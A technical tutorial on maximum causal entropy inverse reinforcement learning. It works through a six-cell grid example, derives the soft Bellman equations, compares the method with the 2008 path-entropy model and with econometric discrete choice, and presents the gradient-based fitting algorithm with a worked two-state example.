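# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning: recovering rewards without adversarial training

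## What it means to recover a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts with records of someone who already behaves well and looks for a reward that would explain what they did. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for this problem. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), quotes the two uses Ng and Russell had in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and supplying the reward for an artificial agent that has to do well in a particular domain.

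Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MCE-IRL) is one method for recovering a reward from behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation at the time. It assumes that the expert usually picks good actions and sometimes picks worse ones. To find a reward, it solves a planning problem exactly for each candidate reward it tries. This takes little computation when the environment is small and fully known, but otherwise quickly becomes computationally demanding.

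### A world of six cells

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$, and the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also has a horizon $T$ (the number of steps before the process ends), or a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, or both. The process is called "Markov" because what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

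Six cells are enough to show all of it:

```
A           B          C
D (start)   E (mud)    F (goal)
```

The expert starts at D and has five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. Moves always succeed, except that walking into the edge of the grid leaves the expert in the same cell. (An icy grid would have different dynamics, where "right" might work nine times in ten and otherwise send the expert sliding somewhere else.) The reward is $-3$ for each step in the mud, $1$ for each step at the goal, and $0$ for each step in any other cell. The horizon is six steps, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

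A policy $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and may depend on the time $t$. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, whose return is the total reward along it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t).$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The short path, D, E, F and then waiting at F, spends one step in the mud and four at the goal, for a return of −3 + 4 = 1. The detour, D, A, B, C, F, F, spends two steps at the goal and avoids the mud, for a return of 2. No path has a higher return than the detour, so an expert who knows the reward and plans well will take it.

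Demonstrations are recorded trajectories of the expert. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the learner's task as finding the reward that "best explains" a set of demonstrations, given the MDP with its reward removed. Much of the disagreement between methods is about what "best explains" should mean.

### Why not simply copy the expert

An alternative to recovering a reward is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning on the demonstrated state-action pairs to train a policy that predicts the action from the state. It needs no reward and no planning. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe its usual failure, in which small errors lead the policy into states the expert rarely visited. The policy has little training data for those states, so it makes further errors.

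The second problem with cloning, which matters more here, is that a clone can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose someone puts up a fence between A and B. A clone of the expert still goes up from D, presses "right" at A, and stands against the fence until time runs out, for a return of 0. Someone who has the reward can plan again with the new dynamics and find that the best remaining option is to cross the mud, for a return of 1. Arora and Doshi make the general point that even a slight change in the dynamics can leave a policy unusable while the reward stays as good as it was. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, but they presented this as a presupposition of the whole field and did not set out to test it.

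Their experiment was closer to a test of succinctness. They built grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions of which a few carried reward, and made 30% of moves fail and go in a random direction. Their IRL method came close to the expert's performance with only a few expert trajectories. A learner that repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more. That learner is a weak baseline, the demonstrations came from an optimal expert, and the features suited the true reward exactly. The experiment is decent evidence that a reward can be a compact summary of behaviour, but it is no evidence that a recovered reward survives a change of environment, because training and testing took place in the same grid. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) claim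 more carefully that a reward can transfer "in principle".

### Too many rewards fit

The qualification is there because demonstrations never single out one reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a constant reward has the same defect. The ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Russell noted in 1998 and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

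Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no optimal policy, and neither does potential shaping, which adds a discounted difference of a state function to the reward. Other ambiguity can cause errors when the environment changes. In the six cells, with the goal worth 1, the detour is optimal for any mud penalty of 2 or more, so a perfect expert who always takes the detour behaves identically at penalties of 3 and 10. With the fence back in place, the best plan at a penalty of 3 is to cross the mud. At a penalty of 10, crossing would bring −10 + 4 = −6, so the best plan is to stay at home. The two rewards fit the original demonstrations equally well but lead to opposite behaviour in the changed grid, and no number of further demonstrations in the original grid could distinguish them.

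Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing, among the rewards that make the expert optimal, one that separates the expert's policy as far as possible from the alternatives. Later "margin" methods built on this idea by requiring the expert to outperform the alternatives by a clear margin. This rules out the zero reward, as long as the expert is optimal.

### An expert who slips

Real experts do not always act optimally. Suppose there are ten demonstrations in the six cells. In eight the expert takes the detour, in one the expert hesitates for a step at D before taking it, and in one the expert walks through the mud. For all ten trajectories to be optimal, their returns must be equal. Write $g$ for the value of a step at the goal and $m$ for a step in the mud. The plain detour returns $2g$ and the hesitant one $g$, so $g = 0$. The muddy walk returns $m + 4g$, which must also equal $2g$, so $m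 = 0$ as well. Only the zero reward makes all ten trajectories optimal, and it loses the preference for the detour that the other eight showed. Gammelli and colleagues describe the same problem in Abbeel and Ng's margin-based algorithm, where a suboptimal expert may leave the optimisation with no better solution than zero weights and a margin of zero.

Maximum margin planning, a later method, softens the requirement by penalising cases where an alternative beats the expert instead of ruling them out. Gammelli and colleagues think this keeps it useful with noisy experts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method still looks for one reward under which the demonstrated behaviour clearly wins, and often there isn't one. They compared methods on GPS traces of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over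 twelve weeks. On 7,403 withheld trips, the routes that maximum margin planning predicted shared 75.3% of their distance with the routes the drivers took. Their own method, a forerunner of MCE-IRL that treats the driver's choice as random but weighted towards better routes, reached 78.8%. Predicting the fastest route got 72.4%. So margin methods with slack in their constraints do somewhat worse when they assume too much of the expert, but they still work.

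MCE-IRL allows for slips by modelling an expert who maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, the causal entropy, and so gives every action some probability. Gleave and Toyer stress that no set of demonstrations is therefore impossible under the model. A blunder through the mud counts as a random mistake. Mistakes that lose more return should be rarer than those that lose less, so the frequency of each kind is evidence about the reward.

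This works only if the mistakes are of that kind. Kim and colleagues object that likelihood-based fitting tends to give high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, whether or not it is right. An expert who has never noticed the detour and wades through the mud nine times in ten will look like someone who hardly minds mud. Kim and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy estimator's error can stay at a fixed size while their own approach, given the same data, gets arbitrarily close to the right set of rewards. But their approach requires an upper bound, set in advance, on how far each demonstrator is from optimal, and someone who has only recordings may not know what bound to set.

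### Matching features

Almost all of this literature restricts the reward to a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of $k$ numbers describing the state and action and $w$ is a list of $k$ weights. In the grid, $\phi$ has two entries, one that equals 1 in the mud and one that equals 1 at the goal, and the true weights are $w^* = (-3, 1)$. Using a separate feature for every state and action removes the restriction but leaves many more weights to estimate.

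The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features along its trajectories:

$$\mu(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi(s_t,a_t)].$$

For the detour they are (0, 2), and for the short way (1, 4). To estimate them for an expert, one averages over the demonstrations; the ten walks above give (0.1, 2.1). Abbeel and Ng's central observation concerns a policy $\pi$ whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, $\mu_E$. Writing $G$ for the expected return under the true reward,

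$$G(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[w^* \cdot \phi(s_t,a_t)] = w^* \cdot \mu(\pi),$$

$$|G(\pi) - G(\pi_E)| = |w^* \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2.$$

If the feature expectations agree exactly, the right-hand side is zero and the two policies earn the same true return, even if the learner does not know $w^*$. In the grid, any policy with feature expectations (0.1, 2.1) earns −0.3 + 2.1 = 1.8, the average return of the ten demonstrations.

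The guarantee is strong, but it covers only return in the original environment. The learner gets the expert's return of 1.8, mistakes included, rather than the 2 that a perfect planner would get. If the expert also cares about something missing from the features, the equality fails, and Abbeel and Ng bound the difference in proportion to the size of what is missing. The argument also puts no condition on the recovered weights. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng used two minutes of demonstration to reproduce each of five driving styles, from careful driving to deliberately crashing into other cars. They found that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but said that their theory did not guarantee anything about them.

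Matching feature expectations does not determine a single policy either. Someone who takes the detour 85% of the time, crosses the mud 10% of the time and stays at D for all six steps the remaining 5% of the time also has feature expectations of (0.1, 2.1), even though none of the ten demonstrations stays at D throughout. Ziebart and colleagues saw this ambiguity as the problem with Abbeel and Ng's proposal, and resolved it by choosing the most random behaviour that still matches the demonstrations' feature expectations.

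### Two ways to search for the reward

Methods that look for a reward under which the resulting policy matches the expert fall into two families. MCE-IRL starts with a candidate reward, computes the best policy for it exactly, compares that policy's feature expectations with the expert's, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. Adversarial imitation, best known from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), never fully solves the planning problem. It alternates small updates to a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and to the policy, which is trained to make that distinction harder. This requires neither a table of states nor known dynamics, and Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL has scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements. With six cells,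 or even six thousand, an exact solution takes very little computing, so the case for adversarial training is much less clear.

Someone with demonstrations from a small, known environment has three questions to answer. How do they fit the reward? Once the fitting stops, is there good reason to trust the result? And can the reward be used in other environments, or would someone following it stay at home after the fence goes up, when the expert would have crossed the mud?

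## Setting up the model: matching the expert with the most random policy

Fitting a reward requires a model of how someone with that reward would behave. Many policies have the same feature expectations as the ten walks in the six cells, and MCE-IRL chooses the most random of them. This choice follows the principle of maximum entropy. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that when several probability distributions fit the known facts, we should use the one with the highest entropy, because any other makes an assumption without evidence.

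### The optimisation problem

Entropy is average surprise. Seeing an action that had probability $p$ carries a surprise of $-\log p$ (with natural logarithms), so an even choice among five actions has entropy $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ and a certain choice has entropy 0. The causal entropy of a policy adds up the surprise of each action along the trajectory, with the usual discount:

$$H(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\big].$$

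Each term depends only on what the expert knows at the moment of acting. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, posed the problem that gives MCE-IRL its name:

$$\max_\pi \; H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\pi) = \mu_E,$$

where the action probabilities in every state at every time must also sum to one.

The policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. If the features and dynamics depend only on the current state and action, though, the solution depends only on the current state and the time. Real experts may still use their memories. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagines ships that enter a narrow channel from the east or the west and turn different ways when they leave it. If equal numbers come from each side, a policy that knows only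 the ship's current cell can't choose the right turn more than half the time. For an expert like this, the state should include the ship's origin.

### Where the reward comes from

Nothing in the problem so far mentions a reward. It appears when one replaces the matching constraint with a penalty, which is the standard way to solve constrained problems. Give each feature a multiplier, collect the multipliers in a list $w$, and form the Lagrangian:

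$$\Lambda(\pi, w) = H(\pi) + w \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E).$$

For each $w$, find the policy that makes $\Lambda$ largest. Then look for the $w$ at which this largest value is smallest; there, the policy's feature expectations equal the expert's. The term $w \cdot \mu_E$ doesn't depend on the policy, so for a fixed $w$ the policy only has to maximise

$$H(\pi) + w \cdot \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(w \cdot \phi(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

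This is the expected return for the reward $r_w(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, plus a bonus for randomness. So the multipliers act as reward weights, although their original purpose was to enforce a constraint. Gleave and Toyer call this reading only "(somewhat) justified", and base it on how closely the resulting equations resemble those of ordinary planning.

To get those equations, start at the last step. Write $Q(a)$ for the worth of action $a$ in some state, which at the last step is just its reward. The best probabilities maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)\,[Q(a) - \log \pi(a)]$ while summing to one. Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the sum and set the derivative for each action to zero:

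$$Q(a) - \log \pi(a) - 1 + \lambda = 0.$$

So $\log \pi(a) = Q(a) - V$, where $V = 1 - \lambda$ is the same for every action. The probabilities must sum to one, so $V = \log \sum_a \exp Q(a)$. Since $Q(a) - \log \pi(a)$ equals $V$ whichever action the expert takes, $V$ is also the most the expert can get from this state, including the bonus.

One step earlier the problem has the same form, except that the worth of an action now includes the value of the state it leads to. Working backwards from $V_T = 0$ gives the soft Bellman equations:

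$$Q_t(s,a) = r_w(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V_t(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a),$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big).$$

Computing $Q_t$ and $V_t$ from the last step to the first is called soft value iteration. It is the same as ordinary value iteration, except that a log-sum-exp over actions replaces the maximum. The difference $Q_t - V_t$ is the soft advantage of an action, and the policy in the last line is the soft-optimal policy, which takes better actions more often but gives every action some probability.

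Ziebart and colleagues' proof that solving for $w$ solves the original problem relies on convexity, whereas Gleave and Toyer describe the problem as non-convex in general. Both are right, because they optimise over different variables. Gleave and Toyer use the action probabilities at each step, which are multiplied together in the feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues use the product of the action probabilities along each whole sequence, and the feature expectations are linear in these products.

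The proof also requires that at least one policy match the expert's features exactly while giving every action some probability. An expert who always took the detour would violate this condition. Only the detour averages two steps at the goal and none in the mud, so a policy that matches (0, 2) must give every other route zero probability, which no finite weights can do. If the environment has random outcomes, a few demonstrations may also include lucky results that no policy could match on average.

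### What the size of the weights means

The entropy bonus has a strong effect in the six cells. Take the true weights, −3 for mud and 1 for the goal. At the last step all five actions in a cell earn the same reward, so each has probability 1/5. With two steps left at C, going down to the goal has $Q = 1 + \log 5$ and every other action has $Q = \log 5$, so the probability of going down is $e/(e+4)$, or about 40%. When we carry the calculation back to the start, we find that the soft-optimal policy follows the plain detour in only 1.3% of its walks. This is because the best possible plan has a total reward of just 2, while six uniformly random choices add $6 \log 5 \approx 9.7$ of entropy. If both rewards are ten times as large, the detour's share rises to 99.9%.

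So the scale of the reward matters here, though it makes no difference to an expert who plans perfectly. One can make this explicit by putting a weight $\alpha$, the temperature, on the entropy bonus. The equations become

$$V_t(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q_t(s,a)/\alpha\big), \qquad \pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s))/\alpha\big).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the policy becomes optimal in the ordinary sense, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches a uniform choice among the actions. Doubling both the temperature and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, so we can infer only the ratio of reward to temperature from behaviour. MCE-IRL therefore sets $\alpha = 1$ by convention.

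The size of the recovered weights then depends on both how consistent the expert is and how much they care. The ten walks will produce larger weights than (−3, 1), because a soft-optimal policy with (−3, 1) would hardly ever take the detour. For the same reason, if one person's demonstrations give the goal a weight of 10 and another's give it 5, the first person doesn't necessarily value the goal more and may just make fewer mistakes. Comparing the mud and goal weights within one expert's reward avoids this problem, because the temperature divides both equally.

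### A guarantee about prediction

Jaynes's principle gives some justification for choosing the most random policy, and a theorem gives another. Suppose a forecaster must assign a probability to each of the expert's actions before seeing it, and incurs the log loss, $-\log p$, when an action to which they gave probability $p$ occurs. The forecaster knows only the dynamics and the expert's feature expectations. Among all policies with those feature expectations, an opponent chooses the one for the expert that maximizes the forecaster's expected loss. By the theorem, the forecaster's best strategy is to predict with the maximum causal entropy policy.

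The soft Bellman equations make this easy to check. If the forecaster uses $\pi = \exp(Q - V)$ and the expert actually follows some policy $\rho$, the expected loss (discounted like the entropy) is

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t,a_t)\big)\right] = V_0(s_0) - w \cdot \mu(\rho) = V_0(s_0) - w \cdot \mu_E.$$

Each $Q_t$ contains the expected value of the next state, so the values cancel until only the value of the start and the total reward remain. Every policy the opponent can choose has the same feature expectations, so they all earn the same total reward and cause the same loss. If the forecaster predicts with a policy other than $\pi$, the opponent can have the expert follow $\pi$. The forecaster then does no better than before, because no prediction has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities.

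Ziebart and colleagues stated this theorem in 2010, though their printed formula lacks a minus sign. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the correct sign and sketch a proof using von Neumann's minimax theorem. The quantity on the right, $V_0(s_0) - w \cdot \mu_E$, is the dual loss, which the fitting algorithm minimises.

The opponent is a thought experiment that explains why a cautious forecaster would choose this policy. It has no parameters, needs no data and is not part of the computation, whereas adversarial imitation trains an actual discriminator.

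The guarantee covers only forecasts of the expert's actions in the original environment, and it assumes that the features and dynamics are right. A forecaster who also knew that the expert tends to hesitate at D could do better. The theorem doesn't show that $w$ is what the expert cares about, since it would also hold for an expert who had no reward but happened to have the same feature expectations.

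### Why the entropy has to be causal

Other natural definitions of entropy can miss randomness in the policy. For example, if we measure the randomness of the actions given the whole sequence of states, later states reveal earlier actions. An expert who was at D and then at A must have gone up, so a policy that tossed a coin at D between up and right would count as having no randomness there. Causal entropy counts that randomness in full, because it conditions each action only on what the expert knows when choosing it.

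One could also measure the entropy of the whole trajectory, states and actions together. Gleave and Toyer show that this total splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{trajectory}) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t H(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) + H(\pi).$$

The sum is the randomness of the environment, which the expert doesn't control. Maximising the sum therefore rewards actions with unpredictable results. On an icy grid, the expert would get a bonus for stepping onto the ice.

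Ziebart's original method ran into trouble of this kind. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues maximised the entropy of a distribution over whole paths. With deterministic dynamics, this makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its return. To cover random dynamics, they multiplied in the transition probabilities:

$$P(\text{path}) \propto \exp(\text{return}) \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

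They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how it goes wrong with an example they simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Ignoring discounting, a safe route always leads to a reward of 1, while a shortcut leads to a reward of either 1 or −100 with equal probability.

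Under the 2008 formula the safe route has weight $e$, the lucky shortcut $\tfrac{1}{2}e$, and the unlucky shortcut $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-100}$, which is practically zero. The shortcut's share is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}e / \tfrac{3}{2}e = 1/3$. Someone who really took it one time in three would have an average return of about −15.8, when a return of 1 was there for the taking. In the causal model the safe route has a soft value of 1 and the shortcut has $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-100) = -49.5$. The probability of the shortcut is

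$$\frac{e^{-49.5}}{e^{-49.5} + e^{1}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-22}.$$

The difference comes from how each method values an action with several possible outcomes:

$$Q_{2008}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}, \qquad Q_{\text{causal}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

The causal equation takes an ordinary average of the outcomes' values, while the 2008 equation takes the log of the average of their exponentials. Good outcomes therefore dominate the 2008 result, and very bad ones barely affect it. For the shortcut, it gives $1 - \log 2 \approx 0.31$ instead of −49.5. The 2008 equation never gives a lower value than the ordinary average, so any error makes a risky action look better than it is.

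The bonus for the environment's randomness is a much smaller problem here. It adds only $\log 2$ for the shortcut, which would double a probability of $10^{-22}$ and leave it still negligible. The 1/3 arises because the path formula lets reward change the odds of chance events. Among the paths that use the shortcut, almost all the probability goes to the lucky one, as though the expert could choose how the coin lands.

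Ziebart and colleagues also gave an exact version of their 2008 model, but it has the same problem and usually takes too much computation to use. It averages over all possible random outcomes, and in each one the expert acts as if they already knew the outcome. In half of the cases the shortcut leads to the reward and gets probability 1/2, and in the other half it gets practically 0, so the average is about 1/4.

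This can also make it impossible to recover a reward. In the 2008 model, the shortcut's probability stays at 1/3 or above however large the penalty for the bad outcome is. If the expert takes the shortcut one time in ten, no pair of values for the two outcomes can fit that behavior. The causal model fits it exactly when the two values differ by about 4.4.

The correction began with *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, in which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues described their earlier treatment of random dynamics as approximate and proposed an exact one. The exact version measures a path's randomness relative to what the environment produces by itself. The environment's part then cancels, leaving the causal entropy. (Their printed recursion seems to be missing a logarithm; with the logarithm added, it is the soft Bellman equation.) The 2010 paper and the thesis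 then named the principle and developed a general theory of it.

The 2010 paper also tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random dynamics, using five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. The optimal controller for the recovered cost did better than the demonstrations, while maximum margin planning did poorly. This is evidence that MCE-IRL can learn from an expert who makes mistakes. The experiment didn't include the 2008 method, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the correction.

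### When the two models agree

With deterministic dynamics each action leads to a single next state, so the average of exponentials has only one term and the two equations for $Q$ are identical. The whole path distribution is identical too. Leaving out discounting, multiply the soft-optimal probabilities along a path:

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) = \exp\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(r_w(s_t,a_t) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - V_t(s_t)\big)\right) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_w(s_t,a_t)\right)}{\exp V_0(s_0)}.$$

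The values cancel as before, leaving the 2008 formula for deterministic environments. The Pittsburgh taxi results are therefore unaffected, because the team modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP with more than 300,000 road segments as states. Older code that uses the 2008 method also works for the six cells, but only if there is no ice on them.

The formula also shows a weakness of both models. The odds between two trajectories depend only on their returns, however similar the trajectories are, a property econometricians call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Mai and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which are the same road except for a trivial stretch. A traveller would probably see two options and choose each half the time, but the model gives each route probability 1/3.

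The six cells have the same defect. At D, "down", "left" and "stay" all leave the expert where they are, so the model counts waiting three times, and adding another action with no effect would make the modelled expert wait even more. It helps to merge actions that always do the same thing before fitting the model. For overlapping routes, Mai and colleagues let the weight on entropy vary between states, in effect giving each state its own temperature. They report that this recovers rewards and trajectories better than the standard model on taxi data and in a grid world.

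### The same model in econometrics

Economists had reached almost the same equations more than twenty years earlier, from a different starting point. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to sequences of decisions, helping to found the field of dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Rust co-wrote, explains the correspondence in detail.

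In the economists' model, the expert never randomises. At every step, each action has an extra reward $\varepsilon(a)$, called a "shock", that the expert sees and the observer doesn't. The expert takes whichever action is best with the shocks included, so the choice looks random only to the observer. For example, someone who crosses the mud one time in ten may be in a hurry on those days.

To get from here to the soft Bellman equations, one has to assume that:

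- The shock adds to the ordinary reward, so that an action brings $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$.
- New shocks arrive at each step, independent of the old ones given the current state, and have no influence on where an action leads.
- The shocks of different actions are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (also known as type 1 extreme value) with mean zero and the same scale $\sigma$.

The set of actions must also be finite. The expected value of the best action is then

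$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)\big)\right] = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big),$$

which is the soft value with temperature $\sigma$. The choice probabilities are those of the soft-optimal policy. Even the entropy bonus has a counterpart. When the expert takes an action that has probability $p$, its shock averages $-\sigma \log p$, because a rare choice needs an unusually strong hidden reason. Averaged over the actions, this is $\sigma$ times the entropy, so what MCE-IRL treats as a bonus for randomness is, for an economist, the expected reward that the observer can't see.

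These assumptions are strong, and according to the survey they are made partly for convenience. Normally distributed shocks would not give such a formula. Requiring new shocks at every step rules out lasting hidden differences, such as a driver's constant dislike of motorways or the origins of Heim's ships. MCE-IRL is formulated without shocks, but its policy has the same form, so it will fit experts who differ in these ways just as badly.

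Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy, such as a lower Danish tax on new cars, and how it would affect their welfare, whereas IRL researchers mostly want a reward for training an agent. Economists also tend to be more explicit about beliefs. Strictly, the transition probabilities in the Bellman equations are the ones the expert believes in, and economists call the assumption that these are the true ones rational expectations. Researchers using MCE-IRL usually make the same assumption without naming it. If an expert wrongly thinks that the ice is safe, the method will then recover a reward with little or no penalty for falling.

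The survey's main objection to the entropy bonus is that it isn't clear why people should care how random their own policy is. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay gave one answer in 2015, using entropy to measure the effort of finding out which option is best, but according to the survey their model covers only a single choice. Users of MCE-IRL can avoid the question by treating the policy only as a forecast, which is all the log loss theorem requires.

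The reason for the expert's odd choices matters more when someone plans with the recovered reward. If those choices were mistakes, it makes sense to drop the entropy bonus and take the detour every time, which earns 2, compared with the expert's average of 1.8. But if the expert had hidden reasons for crossing the mud, an agent that never crosses it will sometimes make the wrong choice. We can't tell from the demonstrations which explanation is true, because both give every action exactly the same probability.

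## Fitting the reward: the algorithm with a worked example

To fit the reward, one looks for the weights that minimise the dual loss, $L(w) = V_0(s_0) - w \cdot \mu_E$. The second term is linear in $w$. For the first, differentiate the soft Bellman equations. The derivative of a log-sum-exp is a weighted average, and here the weights in that average are the policy's own action probabilities:

$$\nabla V_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\Big[\phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

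Following this recursion to the last step gives the expected discounted total of the features from $s$ onwards. The gradient of the loss is therefore

$$\nabla L(w) = \mu(\pi_w) - \mu_E,$$

where $\pi_w$ is the soft-optimal policy for the weights $w$. Changing the weights also changes the policy, but that adds no term, because $\pi_w$ already maximises the Lagrangian and a small change in it has no first-order effect. If $\pi_w$ spends more time at the goal than the expert does, the goal weight is too high and a step down the gradient lowers it. The loss is also convex. For any fixed policy the Lagrangian is linear in $w$, and $L(w)$ is the largest of these linear functions, so it has no false minima.

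### The loop

1. Average the discounted feature totals of the demonstrations to get $\mu_E$, and set $w = 0$.
2. Backward pass: run soft value iteration from $t = T-1$ down to $0$ with the reward $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, and keep the policy $\pi_t(a \mid s)$.
3. Forward pass: let $D_0(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$, and compute the probability of being in each state at each later step, $D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$.
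4. Add up the policy's feature expectations, $\mu(\pi_w) = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \phi(s,a)$.
5. Update the weights, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\mu(\pi_w) - \mu_E)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
6. Repeat from step 2 until $\mu(\pi_w)$ and $\mu_E$ agree closely enough.

The two passes take most of the time. Each goes through every combination of time step, state, action and next state, which takes about $T|S|^2|A|$ multiplications per iteration, or 1,080 for the six cells. Most of those transitions have probability zero, so Heim suggests listing the states that each action can reach and summing over only those. This reduces the count to $T|S||A|$ times the number of reachable states. With 6,000 cells, five actions, 100 steps and moves that always succeed, it falls from 18 billion multiplications to 3 million.

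Two details of Heim's pseudocode would cause errors if copied. The usual way to compute $\log(e^x + e^y)$ without overflow is to add $\log(1 + e^{\min - \max})$ to the larger number, but the guide reverses the sign of that exponent, which makes the soft maximum of 0 and 10 about 20 instead of about 10. The guide also divides each demonstration's features by its length, while its forward pass produces totals over the whole trajectory. The algorithm subtracts one from the other, so both must be on the same scale.

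### Two states and one weight

A small example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch. The expert starts in B and makes two decisions. Each decision in A earns a reward of $\theta$, and each decision in B earns a reward of 0. In 75% of the demonstrations, the expert switches at the first decision.

In the backward pass, the last decision earns the same whichever action the expert picks, so $V_1(A) = \theta + \log 2$ and $V_1(B) = \log 2$. At the start, switching is worth $\theta + \log 2$ and staying is worth $\log 2$. The probability of switching is

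$$\pi_0(\text{switch} \mid B) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{1 + e^{\theta}},$$

the logistic function of $\theta$. The forward pass then puts the expert in A for the second decision with exactly this probability, so it is also the policy's feature expectation. The expert's is 0.75. Setting the two equal gives $e^\theta = 3$, or $\theta = \ln 3 \approx 1.099$.

The loop reaches the same answer gradually. With a step size of 1, each update adds the remaining gap to $\theta$:

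| Updates | $\theta$ | Probability of switching | Gap to 0.75 | Dual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.562 | 0.188 | 1.332 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.608 | 0.142 | 1.301 |
| 3 | 0.580 | 0.641 | 0.109 | 1.283 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.729 | 0.021 | 1.257 |
| Limit | 1.099 | 0.750 | 0 | 1.255 |

At the optimum, the dual loss is $\log 8 - 0.75 \log 3 \approx 1.255$. The policy's causal entropy is also 1.255, with 0.562 from the first decision (75:25 odds) and $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ from the second (50:50 odds). The original problem (finding the most random policy that matches the expert) and the dual problem (finding the weights with the lowest loss) therefore have the same optimal value, as the theory requires.

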